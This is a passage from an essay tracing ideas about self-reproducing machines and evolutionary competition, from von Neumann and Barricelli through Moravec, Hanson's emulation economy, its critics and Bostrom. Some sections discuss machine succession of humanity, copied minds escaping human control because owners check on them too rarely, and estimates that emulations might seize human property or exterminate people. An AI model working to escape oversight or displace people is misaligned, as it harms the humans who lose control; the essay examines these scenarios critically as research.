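Von Neumann compared the description to a gene, five years before biologists knew the structure of DNA. He considered heritable change part of what reproduction means. He noted that crystals also make more of themselves as they grow, but nobody wants to call that reproduction.

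The design meets two of Lewontin's conditions, variation and heredity. It meets the third, differences in reproduction, only if D affects how fast the machine multiplies. A machine that makes forks has no advantage over one that makes spoons, but a machine whose D gathered loose parts might reproduce sooner and become the majority. One of von Neumann's main questions was whether machines could evolve from less efficient types to more efficient ones, though he said this needed a clearer definition of efficiency. He also insisted that calling a machine good or bad is meaningless without specifying the surroundings it works in. His proof shows that heredity in machines is possible but doesn't settle which machines would spread.

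Von Neumann's design also leaves out much of the engineering. The parts come ready-made, and the design does not account for fuel. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of this research, adds that the machine cannot repair itself. Von Neumann later moved the problem to a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states, but died in 1957 before finishing the design. One machine with its description would have filled about 200,000 squares, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995.

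#### Reproduction without evolution

In 1956 the mathematician Edward F. Moore proposed "artificial living plants", machines that would take materials from air, water and soil, use sunlight to make copies of themselves, and be harvested for their materials. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he thought the project would take five to ten years and $50–70 million in the best case. He advised against letting such a machine evolve, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics".

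Moore's remedy is narrower than Butler's demand to destroy every machine. People could keep machines that reproduce, as long as the machines did not pass on changes in their description. Von Neumann had described a suitable method in the discussion after his 1948 lecture, although he was talking about computing errors. A machine that makes one error in 10 billion operations will make about 100 errors in a trillion. If three such machines compare results after every operation and follow the majority, the chance of any error in the trillion operations falls to about one in 33 million.

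After 25 doublings, a single machine and its descendants would have made about 33 million copies. If copying one description took a trillion operations, the expected number of undetected faulty copies would be about one. Most faults would probably harm the machine that carried them, and further checks could make them rarer still. Moore's precaution looks feasible on these figures, but a fast-growing population needs much more accurate copying than a small one.

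### Barricelli's numbers

Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian researcher who had moved from physics into genetics, took reproduction for granted and instead asked what would evolve. In January 1953 he came to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann's group had built one of the first electronic computers, and used the computer at night, when it was free. Dyson writes in *Barricelli's Universe* that one run began at 10:38 p.m. on 3 March 1953, with random numbers drawn from a shuffled pack of cards.

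Barricelli (1962), in *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories*, described a world made of a row of squares, each empty or holding a whole number. In each generation, a rule turns the row into a new one. In his simplest version, tried on paper, the number 3 stays in place and is copied three squares to the right, while −3 is copied three squares to the left. When two numbers land on the same square, a new number may appear there, which serves as a mutation.

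These numbers reproduce, vary and differ in how well they survive. But Barricelli complained that they would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". A population can meet Lewontin's conditions and keep changing without producing anything interesting.

Barricelli thought that cooperation was missing. He favoured the theory of symbiogenesis, which holds that genes descend from independent, virus-like things that joined together. He therefore changed the rule so that a number could reproduce only with the help of a different number. Suppose square 10 holds a 3, square 13 holds a −1, and the rest are empty. The 3 moves three squares to the right, to square 13. Because that square held a −1 in the previous row, a second 3 appears on square 9, one square to the left of where the first began. The −1 moves one square to the left, to square 12, which was empty in the previous row,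 so it does not reproduce.

Under this rule, numbers formed patterns that reproduced as wholes, which Barricelli called symbioorganisms. Some repaired themselves after he deleted part of them, and some exchanged numbers in a way that resembled sexual crossing. Parasites also appeared. The pattern 1, −2, 1, 1, −2 followed by an empty square fell apart when alone, but beside the pattern 1, −1 it reproduced normally and gradually destroyed its host.

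The larger runs, in worlds of 512 squares, often failed. Within a few hundred generations one primitive pattern might fill the whole world, so collisions no longer produced mutations and evolution stopped. In other runs a parasite apparently used up its hosts and then died out, leaving disorder in which nothing lasted. Barricelli overcame both problems by applying different rules in different regions and swapping segments between parallel worlds every few hundred generations. He admitted he did not fully understand why this worked, and concluded that other combinations of rules would probably fail.

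The best runs lasted more than 5,000 generations. Barricelli then tested the results by putting patterns from different generations side by side. One from generation 5,000 eliminated a related pattern from generation 1,800 in about 25 generations. Evolution had improved the patterns' ability to survive in that world, but it had slowed after generation 1,800, and nothing suggests it would have continued to produce greater complexity.

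In 1959 and 1960 Barricelli had the patterns play a simple board game. When two of them competed for the same square, the computer read part of each as a strategy for the game, and the winner took the square. *From Idea to Reality* reports that play improved in several runs, though not consistently, and that in one run a parasite prevented its host from improving further.

These experiments showed that selection could operate inside a computer. The parasites are especially relevant to arguments about machines because they spread by destroying what they depended on, and selection did not stop them. But the numbers competed only with other numbers, for squares in a memory that people controlled. Barricelli warned readers not to credit them with too many properties of living things. An author who argues that such a process threatens humanity also has to show that humans and machines compete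 for the same things.

### Moravec's mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec made that argument in *Mind Children* (1988). He started from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that the first things to evolve on Earth were clay crystals. On this theory, the crystals came to use carbon compounds as tools, until the compounds could reproduce without them and took over. Moravec predicted a second takeover of the same kind. He argued that people already pass on much of what they know through culture rather than genes, and that machines do a growing share of maintaining that culture. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he believed, the culture would no longer need human bodies.

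He then argued that machines would outcompete biological humans. Even well-meaning machines would occupy the same niche, he wrote, and machines only as clever as people would cost less to make and run, so the same resources would support more of them. They would also improve within decades, while human bodies stayed much the same. He expected a personal computer to match the brain's computing power by about 2030.

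Moravec thought that people had little choice but to build such machines. A country that gave up the technology would fall behind its enemies or trading partners, and its reasons for abstaining would then count for little. Butler's manufacturer faced the same predicament. A worldwide halt would remove the competition, but Moravec rejected that too, arguing that an asteroid or a deadly virus would sooner or later wipe out a humanity that had stopped advancing.

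The first part of this reply explains why a single country would find it hard to stop. The second part shows at most that people need powerful technology in the long run, not that they need machines able to replace them, or that they need them soon. A delay of a century would add very little to the risk from asteroids.

Moravec welcomed the outcome. He regarded the machines as humanity's children, who would help their parents for a time and then seek their own fortunes while the parents faded away. He thought little need be lost, since the machines would be able to remember almost everything about us and would have a reason to do so. He thought individuals might even join them by having their minds transferred into computers.

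Butler described humanity's successors in terms as flattering as Moravec's, yet he called for war against them. The two disagree less about what will happen than about what would count as a loss. In 1863 Butler thought it would be bad for humans to become the inferior race, even if they lived comfortably. Moravec wants knowledge and minds to continue, and cares little what they are made of. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, later welcomed succession too.

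Moravec's own argument makes his comparison of machines with children harder to accept. Parents bring up their children, so they can hope to pass on some of their values. But if competition decides which machines multiply, the machines will keep human values only where those values help them to compete, or at least hinder them very little. They might store our music as a historical record and never play it. George Eliot's worry also applies, since a perfect archive of human culture would be worth much less if nobody were conscious to enjoy it. Moravec therefore needs some reason beyond the machines' success in competition to think that they will be worth having as heirs.

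### George Dyson's return to Butler

The historian George Dyson took the title of his book *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997) from Butler's letter. Dyson, the son of the physicist Freeman Dyson, grew up around the Institute where Barricelli had run his experiments. His book traces ideas about machine life and collective minds from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which compares the state to an artificial man, through Butler and von Neumann to the internet. It also introduced the largely forgotten Barricelli to a wider audience.

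Dyson himself argues that intelligence is emerging in the network of computers as a whole, with people as part of it. His subtitle calls this "the evolution of global intelligence". In his account, nobody designs this intelligence. It grows as programs spread, combine and come to depend on one another, much as Barricelli's numbers did. He argues that people take part willingly because the network rewards them, and that making computers easier to operate also helps computers operate people. In the preface he describes humans, nature and machines as players in a game. He sides with nature, but suspects that nature is "on the side of the machines".

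Dyson's version is gentler than Moravec's, with symbiosis in place of succession. It resembles the treatise in *Erewhon*, where machines also advance by being useful. Dyson doesn't claim that humans will die out, and unlike Butler, he doesn't call for war against the machines.

His account works better for programs than for the global mind. Programs plausibly meet Lewontin's conditions, as many other products do. But there is only one global network, and it leaves no offspring. Selection can act on the programs inside it, but that is no reason to expect the network to become more intelligent, just as selection among the animals in a forest doesn't make the forest more intelligent. The programs might also evolve in ways that damage the network, as the parasites did in Barricelli's worlds.

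## Robin Hanson's economy of copied minds, 1994–2016

Moravec suggested that people might keep up with the machines by moving their minds into computers. Robin Hanson, an AI researcher who later became an economist, asked what would happen to wages if they did. A mind that runs as software can be copied as easily as other files, so an employer who needs a thousand good lawyers would only have to find one and copy that lawyer's mind.

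In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) assumed that artificial intelligence would prove very hard, so that computers would match the power of the brain well before anyone could program them to think. He supposed that scientists would meanwhile learn how small parts of the brain, such as single cells, respond to signals. They could then take a particular person's brain apart, record every part and connection, and run the whole model on a computer. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new kind of machine, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works. The result would be an *emulation*, a working software copy of one person's brain, which Hanson called an "upload" in 1994 and later an "em". It would act as that person acts, whether or not it felt anything, so it could do that person's job.

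### Why copying drives wages down

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who already runs on a computer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start with little beyond her skills. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living on a contract lawyer's wage. If the wage is high enough, she agrees even when the copy has to borrow money to buy its own hardware.

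The copy thinks as she does, so it will accept the same offer. More copies compete for work and lower the wage, and the copying continues until the wage reaches the lowest she would accept. Other lawyers can't protect themselves by refusing to be copied, because Hanson's argument requires only a few willing people, enough that they can't conspire to keep wages up. Many of the original lawyers lose their work even though there are more lawyers than ever, and copies of one woman make up a large part of the profession.

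A calculation with invented figures shows how many copies this would take. In a footnote, Hanson mentions a model in which output is roughly a product of powers of labour and capital. A simple case is

output = A × √(K × L)

where L is the number of workers, K is the amount of capital, such as buildings and machines, and A stands for technology. Employers hire until one more worker would add no more than the wage, which gives

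wage = (A / 2) × √(K / L)

With capital and technology fixed, the wage is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of workers. Suppose a lawyer earns $50 an hour and an emulation costs $2 an hour to run. For the wage to fall to $2, a factor of 25, the workforce has to grow by a factor of 25 × 25 = 625, or about 9.3 doublings. This would take about 230 years for a human population that doubled every 25 years, but less than ten months for copies that doubled every month.

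| Workers | Hourly wage | Total wages per hour | Income from capital per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 25 | $10 | $250 | $250 |
| 625 | $2 | $1,250 | $1,250 |

Each worker earns a twenty-fifth of the old wage, but the economy is 25 times larger. Someone who owned all the capital at the start could stop working and still be far richer than before, while someone who owned nothing would have to compete with software for $2 an hour, which is too little to feed a person.

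The wage depends on the ratio of capital to workers, so it falls more slowly if capital grows too. If capital also grew 25-fold, the workforce would have to grow 15,625-fold to bring the wage down to $2. If capital grew as fast as the workforce, the wage would stay at $50. If copies double every month and capital doubles every year, the wage reaches $2 after 10.1 months, instead of 9.3 with fixed capital. After that, copies can multiply only as fast as capital does. This is the Malthusian equilibrium, which ordinary people have escaped for a few centuries because their economies grew faster than their populations.

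Hanson's conclusion therefore requires that copies can multiply faster than the rest of the economy grows. Every copy needs a computer, so copies can multiply only as fast as factories can build computers. If factories built them slowly, emulations would bid up the price of hardware, and the wage would settle at that higher price instead of at $2.

### Whose copies multiply

This argument about wages becomes one about evolution because people differ in the pay they will accept. Suppose three equally skilled lawyers refuse to work for less than $30, $10 and $3 an hour. Once the wage falls below $10, only the third still makes copies. A fourth lawyer insists on $5 but does twice as much in an hour. An employer can get the third lawyer's hourly output from her for $2.50, so her copies take over. Hanson notes that wages per unit of output are what matter, so selection favours a combination of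 ability and willingness to work for low pay.

The process meets Lewontin's conditions unusually well. A copy begins with the original's whole mind, including its values, whereas a child resembles its parents only partly and may reject everything they believe. Hanson had considered the slower human version, in which groups that value large families take over. His example was the Hutterites, a religious group in North America whose families had averaged nine children for a century. He thought the world was changing too fast for this kind of selection to keep up, but argued that with emulations it would catch up again.

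Investors would also aid this selection. Those who lend money for new copies want to be repaid, so they would look for the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". This resembles Darwin's unconscious selection, since each lender thinks only of repayment.

Hanson expected selection to favour people whose choices bring their line of copies the highest long-term return. People who copy themselves just for the company would have many copies for a while, but those copies would hold little wealth and would not win in the long run. People too reluctant to copy themselves would be rare from the start. Leisure would survive where it raises the long-term return, while "frills" that don't would disappear. Nick Bostrom later built his own argument on a similar point.

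Attitudes to death would change too. A copy might take on a venture that would probably leave it bankrupt and without a computer to run on. Many people would regard that as dying. Others would compare it to forgetting a party after drinking too much, since an earlier version of them would live on. People who see it this way can take gambles that others refuse, and some of those gambles succeed. The wish for children would become less common, because a new child needs years of care and an adult copy can start work at once.

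### Taxes instead of a ban

Hanson was excited by this prospect and wanted to prepare for it. He argued that almost everyone could end up better off, because total wealth would rise. He advised people who depended on wages to acquire other assets, such as shares in firms that lend to emulations. If governments had to step in, he thought they should tax emulations and copies and pay the proceeds to those who would otherwise lose. He admitted in a footnote that, if every copy counts as a person, this would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

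Hanson opposed a ban for much the same reason as Moravec, that some other country would go ahead. He added that delay would make matters worse because computers would keep getting cheaper, so the first emulations could multiply as soon as they arrived and quickly fill almost every job. He also warned against segregating emulations or treating them as property, arguing that groups that live and trade together rarely massacre each other, whereas separated groups often fight.

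These measures protect human incomes and perhaps human lives, but they barely affect which values are selected. Taxing copies makes copying more expensive for everyone, yet still favors those willing to live on the least. Hanson told readers who didn't want to be copied to get used to "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage".

### The frontier and the dream time

Hanson then applied the same reasoning to space. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) describes a scenario in which colonists settle around a star, build up their colony and then send "seeds" to more distant stars, and nobody can enforce a claim to an unsettled star. Colonists may have many different goals, but those at the front of the wave of colonization will be the ones whose way of life keeps them there.

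Suppose, with invented figures, that each star is ten light-years from the next and the trip takes 20 years. One group spends 100 years at each star making it pleasant before moving on, and another spends only ten. The first advances ten light-years every 120 years, and the second advances the same distance every 30. After 1,200 years the first group is 100 light-years out, while the second is 400 light-years out and has had first pick of everything in between. The people at the front are there because they moved on sooner, even if they like comfort too.

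The result depends on many rounds of settling and leaving. *Space races*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes instead that a civilisation could send probes over very long distances from the start. It points out that this would mean few generations, so internal competition might lead to different strategies. Hanson also left room for another outcome in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), where the mix of personalities among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate.

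In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson used the argument to describe the present. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, and the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Growth on that scale must therefore stop, but groups that favour large families can keep multiplying until income per head is close to subsistence. Rich people today can get by despite false beliefs and habits that leave them with few descendants. Hanson thinks later generations will see our era as a "dreamtime", when such delusions shaped history. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, borrowed the phrase for his 2014 essay on "Moloch".

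The physical limit means that wealth can't outgrow population forever, but population will keep growing only if the children of large families keep wanting large families, generation after generation. If enough Hutterite children left the group and had two children each, its high birth rate would never make it a majority. Hanson also makes an exception for "strong central controls" on reproduction. Emulations suit his argument better than Hutterites do, because a copy is much less likely than a child to reject the values it inherits.

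### *The Age of Em*

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expanded the 1994 paper into a detailed description of a society of emulations, which he expects within roughly a century. Most would be copies of about a thousand people, working near subsistence level in a few dense, hot cities and running about a thousand times faster than a human brain. The economy would double every month, compared with about every fifteen years now. The era might last only a year or two, but the emulations would experience millennia. Humans could no longer earn a living by working, but as a group they could retire wealthy because they would have owned everything from which the new economy grew.

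In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Alexander describes some of the labour arrangements that copying allows. A hospital could save a copy of a surgeon after one good night's sleep, have it operate until it is tired, then delete it and start again from the rested version, so nobody has to sleep again. Or a worker could take a holiday every day while a thousand copies, made each morning, work for 24 hours and then end. Every copy would remember a life of continual holidays, although 99.9% of the firm's staff would be at work at any moment. These schemes work only with people who don't mind that a copy ends, and those are the people the economy would copy.

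Hanson doesn't regard this future as a catastrophe. He notes that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived near subsistence. Poor emulations would escape much of what makes poverty miserable now. They need not suffer hunger, sickness or dirt, and most of their work would be at least modestly interesting. Nearly everyone would be poor, so they would not feel inferior to richer neighbours. They could also retire by running very slowly, which costs little. He had already predicted in the dream time post that our distant descendants would be "basically happy".

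He also holds that our descendants' lives can be good even if they don't share our values. Foragers would have disliked much about farming life, and farmers would dislike much about ours. He grants that rejecting the emulations' way of life may keep some readers true to their core values. But he asks them first to see that world as its residents would, and to consider how those residents might criticize ours.

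This is a serious position, and Alexander admits that it is hard to answer on utilitarian grounds if everyone in the new world is happy. One weakness is that the residents are a very unusual sample, because the economy has copied the people who like such a life and left out those who don't, much as a survey of a firm's longest-serving employees leaves out everyone who quit. Their contentment would be real and would count in favour of their lives, but it would not show that a person of more ordinary tastes had gained anything from being replaced. Alexander himself answers that his values may be provincial and arbitrary, but he would defend them anyway.

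### Caplan's docile slaves

Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's, accepted the premise of copied brains for the sake of argument but predicted a very different society. His review on Econlib (2016) starts from Hanson's own claim that the economy would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't then choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who never complain. If they did, most of the friendships, clans and love affairs in Hanson's book would disappear.

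Caplan (2016) argued a month later that most people would not see emulations as human, and that the law would not treat them as human either. Humans would decide at the start whose brains to copy and under what conditions, so they could enslave the emulations. Slave owners usually have trouble finding out how much a slave can do, but an owner of emulations could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, record what they achieved, and threaten all later copies with pain if they did less. Owners would also breed emulations for docility, as farmers do with livestock, so there would be little danger of revolt. Caplan adds that he doesn't believe emulations would be conscious, and on that view the result would be splendid because humans would be rich and there would be no victims.

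Caplan expects the copied minds to become people's livestock, the reverse of what Butler feared, because he assumes a breeder stays in charge throughout. Butler's machines escaped their breeders because people kept handing over control. That could happen with copied minds too, since humans are so much slower. Peter McCluskey pointed out in a comment under Caplan's post that an owner who checked on his workers once a day would leave them alone for three or four years of their own time.

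Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, that he had claimed only that there was no good reason to expect most emulations to be slaves, not that none would be. He argued that most people in history were not slaves, even where competition was fierce. Threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work, he wrote, and emulations would resemble the few hundred most productive people alive today, whom nobody motivates by torture. Caplan had cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked well under fear of execution. Hanson answered that slave workers in Stalin's Russia were not known for high productivity.

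In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either have to trust that their copies would be well treated or die against their will. This is a good point about the first few volunteers, but it applies less to later copies, because once a file exists, its holder no longer needs anyone's trust. Hanson himself had warned in 1994 that pirates might steal a copy and torture millions of duplicates into working as slaves.

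Hanson and Caplan agree that competition will select the most productive workers, but they disagree about who those are. Caplan's answer looks more likely for dull, repetitive tasks, and Hanson's for work that needs initiative, since a person who only follows orders won't notice when the orders are wrong. Both kinds of worker could therefore exist in the same economy.

Caplan also attacked the hope that humans would keep their property. If each generation of emulations has only a 0.5% chance of seizing it, and about a hundred generations pass in a human year, the chance over the year is around 40% (1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>). Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. According to Caplan's account on Econlib (2016) of a later public debate, Hanson put the chance that emulations would exterminate mankind within a year at 30%. Caplan was not worried, because he expected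 the emulations to be docile, though docility would also remove most of their human character.

The economists also disagreed about growth. Hanson based his one-month doubling time partly on how quickly machines can make more machines. A 3D printer of the time could print half its own parts in about three days, so if the other half took ten times as long, it could reproduce in five weeks. Caplan thought that shortages, regulation and even zoning would prevent such fast growth, and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson answered that similar doubts would have ruled out farming and industry, each of which sped up growth by more than fifty times. The wage argument doesn't depend on his figure, because wages fall whenever copies multiply faster than capital, even if both take years to double.

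### Alexander's economy without people

Alexander thought that Hanson had kept his emulations too human. In his Slate Star Codex review, he argued that once a mind is software, employers can adjust it. Drugs already suppress sexual desire, and stimulants sharpen concentration. In an emulation, an employer could make similar changes to one brain region without harming a body, and could restore a backup if something went wrong. Workers might become unable to let their minds wander. An employer might also control the part of the brain that produces pleasure, so that a worker never wanted to think about anything except the task. Alexander considers this worse than slavery because a slave can still wish to be elsewhere.

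Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* places such workers near one end of a scale that runs from the present economy to one without people. In its example, a battery company profitably replaces its inventor, then its staff, then its chief executive with software. Its shareholders become banks that lend only to increase their own value, and its customers become other companies of the same kind. The essay then reduces this economy to two firms, one that turns steel into mining robots and one that uses the robots to produce steel. Together they could grow indefinitely without making anything for anybody.

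It is less clear why such a loop would take over. Somebody owns the two firms at the start, and owners usually want to spend some of their profits. The argument therefore depends on firms that reinvest all their profits growing faster than firms that pay some out, until they make up most of the economy. Owners or governments could interrupt this selection among firms as long as they still controlled the firms. The loop might also run without interfering with people. Alexander thought that humans could survive beside it for some time, living off their investments.

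Hanson's reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, addresses the version of the argument in Alexander's review. He accuses Alexander of undervaluing what human habits do. Hanson argues that breaks raise productivity even in motivated workers, that mind-wandering helps people notice hidden problems and opportunities, and that workers who attend to friendships and office politics often do better than those who only finish their tasks. Love and sex, he adds, help people form such bonds. He thinks all these traits exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so he expects employers to repair and reuse them before they consider discarding them. He also teases Alexander, who had a full-time job and wrote long essays in the evenings, for finding value only in leisure.

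Hanson is probably right that crudely cutting out everything except work would produce bad workers. But his reply defends human traits only as far as they are useful. A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that a firm would surely prefer an emulation that did the same work with 10% less computing power. If part of a mind could be removed without reducing output, copies without it could work for less than the others, and near subsistence even a small saving determines which copies earn enough to keep running. Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances and limits his confidence to the early part of the era.

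### Emulations and trained networks

Hanson assumed that people will copy brains before they can build intelligence in some other way. For the book, he asked AI researchers how far their fields had come in the past twenty years, and they typically said 5–10% of the way to human ability. At that pace, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries. Alexander objected that published surveys of AI researchers gave much earlier dates, and that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology in detail. The first aeroplanes did not flap their wings, and researchers were still struggling to emulate a worm with only a few neurons. So far he has been right about which would come first, since trained neural networks now do a good deal of paid work and nobody has emulated a human brain.

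Hanson's wage argument partly applies to trained networks, because a trained network is also a file that can be copied. Where a network can do the whole of a job, the price of that job should fall towards the cost of running another copy. His argument about values applies less well. The contract lawyer has a wage below which she refuses to work, and selection acts on differences in that wage. A network need not have such a wage, and whatever it earns goes to the company that runs it. Developers can also try to train a network to be willing instead of searching for a willing person. Much of what reassures Hanson about the future he describes is that its inhabitants would be people, who remember human lives and care about their friends and their work. Nothing guarantees this for a network, which gets its human inheritance from text and other human records, and from what its developers choose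 to reward.

Hanson still expects a similar economic transition. The critique *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a post in which Hanson predicts that within the next few centuries the world economy may start to double every few months.

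## Nick Bostrom on evolution without a controller, 2004–2014

Hanson expected competition among copied minds to produce a world that its inhabitants would like. Nick Bostrom started from much of the same economics but asked whether competition might leave no one capable of enjoying anything. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004), first circulated in draft in 2001, describes two futures in which technology keeps advancing while everything people value disappears. The loss happens gradually, through competition, rather than through wars, plagues or other sudden disasters.

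Bostrom claims that nobody has good grounds for ruling out either future, though he doesn't predict them. He also claims that if competition does lead toward either one, only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could prevent it.

### What the record of progress shows

Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, named after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. This view holds that because evolution has gone from simple replicators to conscious minds, and culture has since added science and longer lives, we can trust the process to continue in a good direction.

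His first objection is that the record might be luck, and that we would see the same record whether or not it was. Suppose, with invented figures, that life arises on a million planets. On one hypothesis it leads to intelligent observers on 90% of them, and on another on only 0.1%. A visitor who picked a planet at random and found intelligent observers there would have evidence favouring the first hypothesis by 900 to 1. But we did not pick our planet at random. Any observers who look back over their own planet's history will find an unbroken rise to intelligence, even if theirs is one of only a thousand planets where it happened. Bostrom calls this an *observation selection effect*. The argument assumes that there are enough planets that intelligent observers would exist somewhere on either hypothesis. Bostrom accepts that a detailed study of how evolution went might overcome this problem.

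Bostrom's second objection is simpler, and the rest of the essay depends on it. Even if the rise of intelligence was nearly inevitable, the trend could stop or reverse, because a trait spreads only while it helps its bearers reproduce.

### The mindless outsourcers

The first scenario begins with emulations and proceeds in small steps:

1. Some people upload their minds and make many copies.
2. Neuroscience advances until engineers can isolate one mental faculty, such as arithmetic, and connect it to parts of other minds.
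3. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners. This makes them more productive, so more modules adopt the standard.
4. Uploads begin to hire specialist modules for arithmetic, then for language, and finally for deciding how to run their own lives.
5. Uploads that still do these things for themselves resemble people who knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient, so over time they lose out.

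This evolution may end with modules and vast networks of modules, but nothing organised like a human mind. If none of these systems is conscious, the result is a rich and clever society that Bostrom calls uninhabited. He would count conscious machines as inhabitants.

This resembles George Eliot's planet of unconscious machines, but Bostrom also explains how it could come about. Customers buy arithmetic from whoever sells it cheaply, and a supplier has no reason to pay for whatever makes an arithmetician aware of the sum, so consciousness could disappear without anyone setting out to remove it.

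Bostrom admits that the fifth step is open to doubt. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module made to fit it, and both might need a matching module to direct them. Human-sized minds would then remain the most efficient unit. He refers to the economist Ronald Coase's work on the size of firms, which holds that a firm keeps a task in-house when dealing with outsiders would cost more. Real firms outsource a great deal, but freelancers have not replaced them. Bostrom replies that human minds evolved under the limits of human neurons, and that the best design without those limits could be very different.

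The step from outsourcing to unconsciousness is weaker still. Bostrom compares networks of modules to corporations and states, which most people assume feel nothing beyond what their members feel. But his modules would exchange signals at high bandwidth, much as parts of a brain do, rather than through meetings and memos, so such a network might be conscious as a whole. Without a theory of which systems are conscious, the scenario can show only that consciousness could be lost.

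### All work and no fun

In the second scenario, agents remain conscious but give up what makes life worth living, such as the humour, love, games, art and friendship that people enjoy for their own sake. Bostrom suggests that the fittest agents of the future may do nothing but repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". He calls agents *eudaemonic*, from the Greek word for flourishing, if they keep both consciousness and activities enjoyed for their own sake.

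Bostrom answers the objection that evolution gave us these tastes by arguing that they suit an environment that no longer exists. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly anybody does. Like Hanson, he expects people who want large families, or dislike contraception, to become the majority if technology and society stop changing.

Bostrom (2009) notes that the Hutterites have kept growing despite high rates of defection, so the earlier difficulty, that children may leave the group, is less serious than it looks. If couples have nine children and half of them leave, an average of 4.5 remain to replace each pair of parents.

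Uploads would multiply much faster, and Bostrom thinks their numbers could double in days. Settling space would not provide enough room for long. Suppose settlers spread outwards at the speed of light and find resources everywhere. The volume they hold grows with the cube of its radius, so it doubles when the radius grows by 26%. After a thousand years of expansion the next doubling takes another 260 years, and after ten thousand years it takes 2,600. A population that doubles every century, let alone every few days, will outgrow the space it can reach.

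The mismatch with our environment can't explain everything, because people were dancing and joking long before contraception. Bostrom explains many of these activities as signals that are hard to fake. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so peahens have evolved to prefer it. Poetry may advertise intelligence in the same way, and a lavish party may advertise wealth. Perhaps future minds will also need to advertise their qualities, and play and even consciousness will survive because they do this well.

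Bostrom can't exclude this but gives three reasons not to count on it. First, much display in nature serves to attract mates, but software can reproduce without mating. Second, advanced agents could hire auditors to inspect them directly, much as a bank today asks for a customer's statements and gives little weight to a Rolex. Third, some displays have no value in themselves. For example, rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth at potlatch ceremonies.

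In *Superintelligence 17*, an online discussion of Bostrom's later restatement of the argument, someone asked why men don't already court women with an accountant's certificate if audits can replace display. Readers answered that the first man to try it would look strange, and that waving a bank statement shows money but poor social skills. A display often demonstrates several things at once, including some that nobody has listed for an auditor to check. That advantage would shrink if an auditor could run copies of a mind through thousands of test situations. Bostrom's case is therefore stronger for software, which his scenario is about, than for anyone with a body.

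### Two ways to lose

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which eudaemonic agents might be outcompeted. Rivals might take their resources until the eudaemonic agents die out, or the eudaemonic agents might survive, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. These are the capped and uncapped cases of the earlier example with two growth rates.

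Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could keep their property for ever, and he calls even the second outcome a disaster, because the competitors would consume space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. Secure property rights would protect what eudaemonic agents already own, but faster colonists would still be first to reach the unclaimed resources of Hanson's cosmic commons.

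This judgement counts a missed opportunity as a loss on the same scale as destruction. Somebody who cares mainly about the people who already exist might be content with a safe and prosperous minority. Bostrom also qualifies the judgement later in the essay, where he says that robots that own property but feel nothing could reduce the eudaemonic share and still be beneficial if they enlarged the total. In invented figures, 10% of an economy of 10,000 is worth more to eudaemonic agents than 90% of an economy of 100. The amount they have to live on is what matters, and we can infer little about it from a falling share until we know whether their competitors created the extra wealth or got to it first.

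Bostrom rejects the idea that the winners would deserve their victory because they were fitter. If a plague killed every mammal, he points out, it would have proved fitter than they were, but nobody would call that a good result.

### Stopping the variants or changing what pays

Bostrom sees only two ways to prevent evolution from taking a bad course. A society could stop non-eudaemonic variants from arising, or it could arrange for eudaemonic agents to be the ones that multiply.

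The first method would require more than accurate copying. A program can check a copy against the original before running it, and Bostrom grants that advanced societies could reduce copying errors almost to nothing. But even a perfectly copied mind could come to want different things as it grows up, learns, acquires new abilities or combines with other minds. To rule out such changes, a society might have to ban experiments and reforms altogether, which he thinks would be undesirable in itself. In a footnote, he suggests that, as a partial safeguard, an upload about to modify itself could give an unmodified copy the authority to reverse the change.

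Bostrom argues that even without copying errors, the winning variant would already exist, because some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. He sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people. He reserves prevention for special cases, such as laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

The second method changes the *fitness function*, the rule that determines how many copies each type leaves. Laws and customs already do this in every society. Bostrom rejects an outright ban on outsourcing as wasteful, because outsourcing would be the best way to do many jobs. He prefers taxing it and subsidising eudaemonic minds.

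Suppose outsourcers and eudaemonic agents each hold 100 units of wealth, and the number of copies of each type grows in proportion to its wealth. Outsourcers' wealth grows by 3% a period and eudaemonic agents' by 2%, so after one period they have 103 and 102 units. A tax that moves half a unit from the outsourcers to the eudaemonic agents leaves each group with 102.5. As long as somebody collects the tax, both groups grow at 2.5% a period and neither displaces the other.

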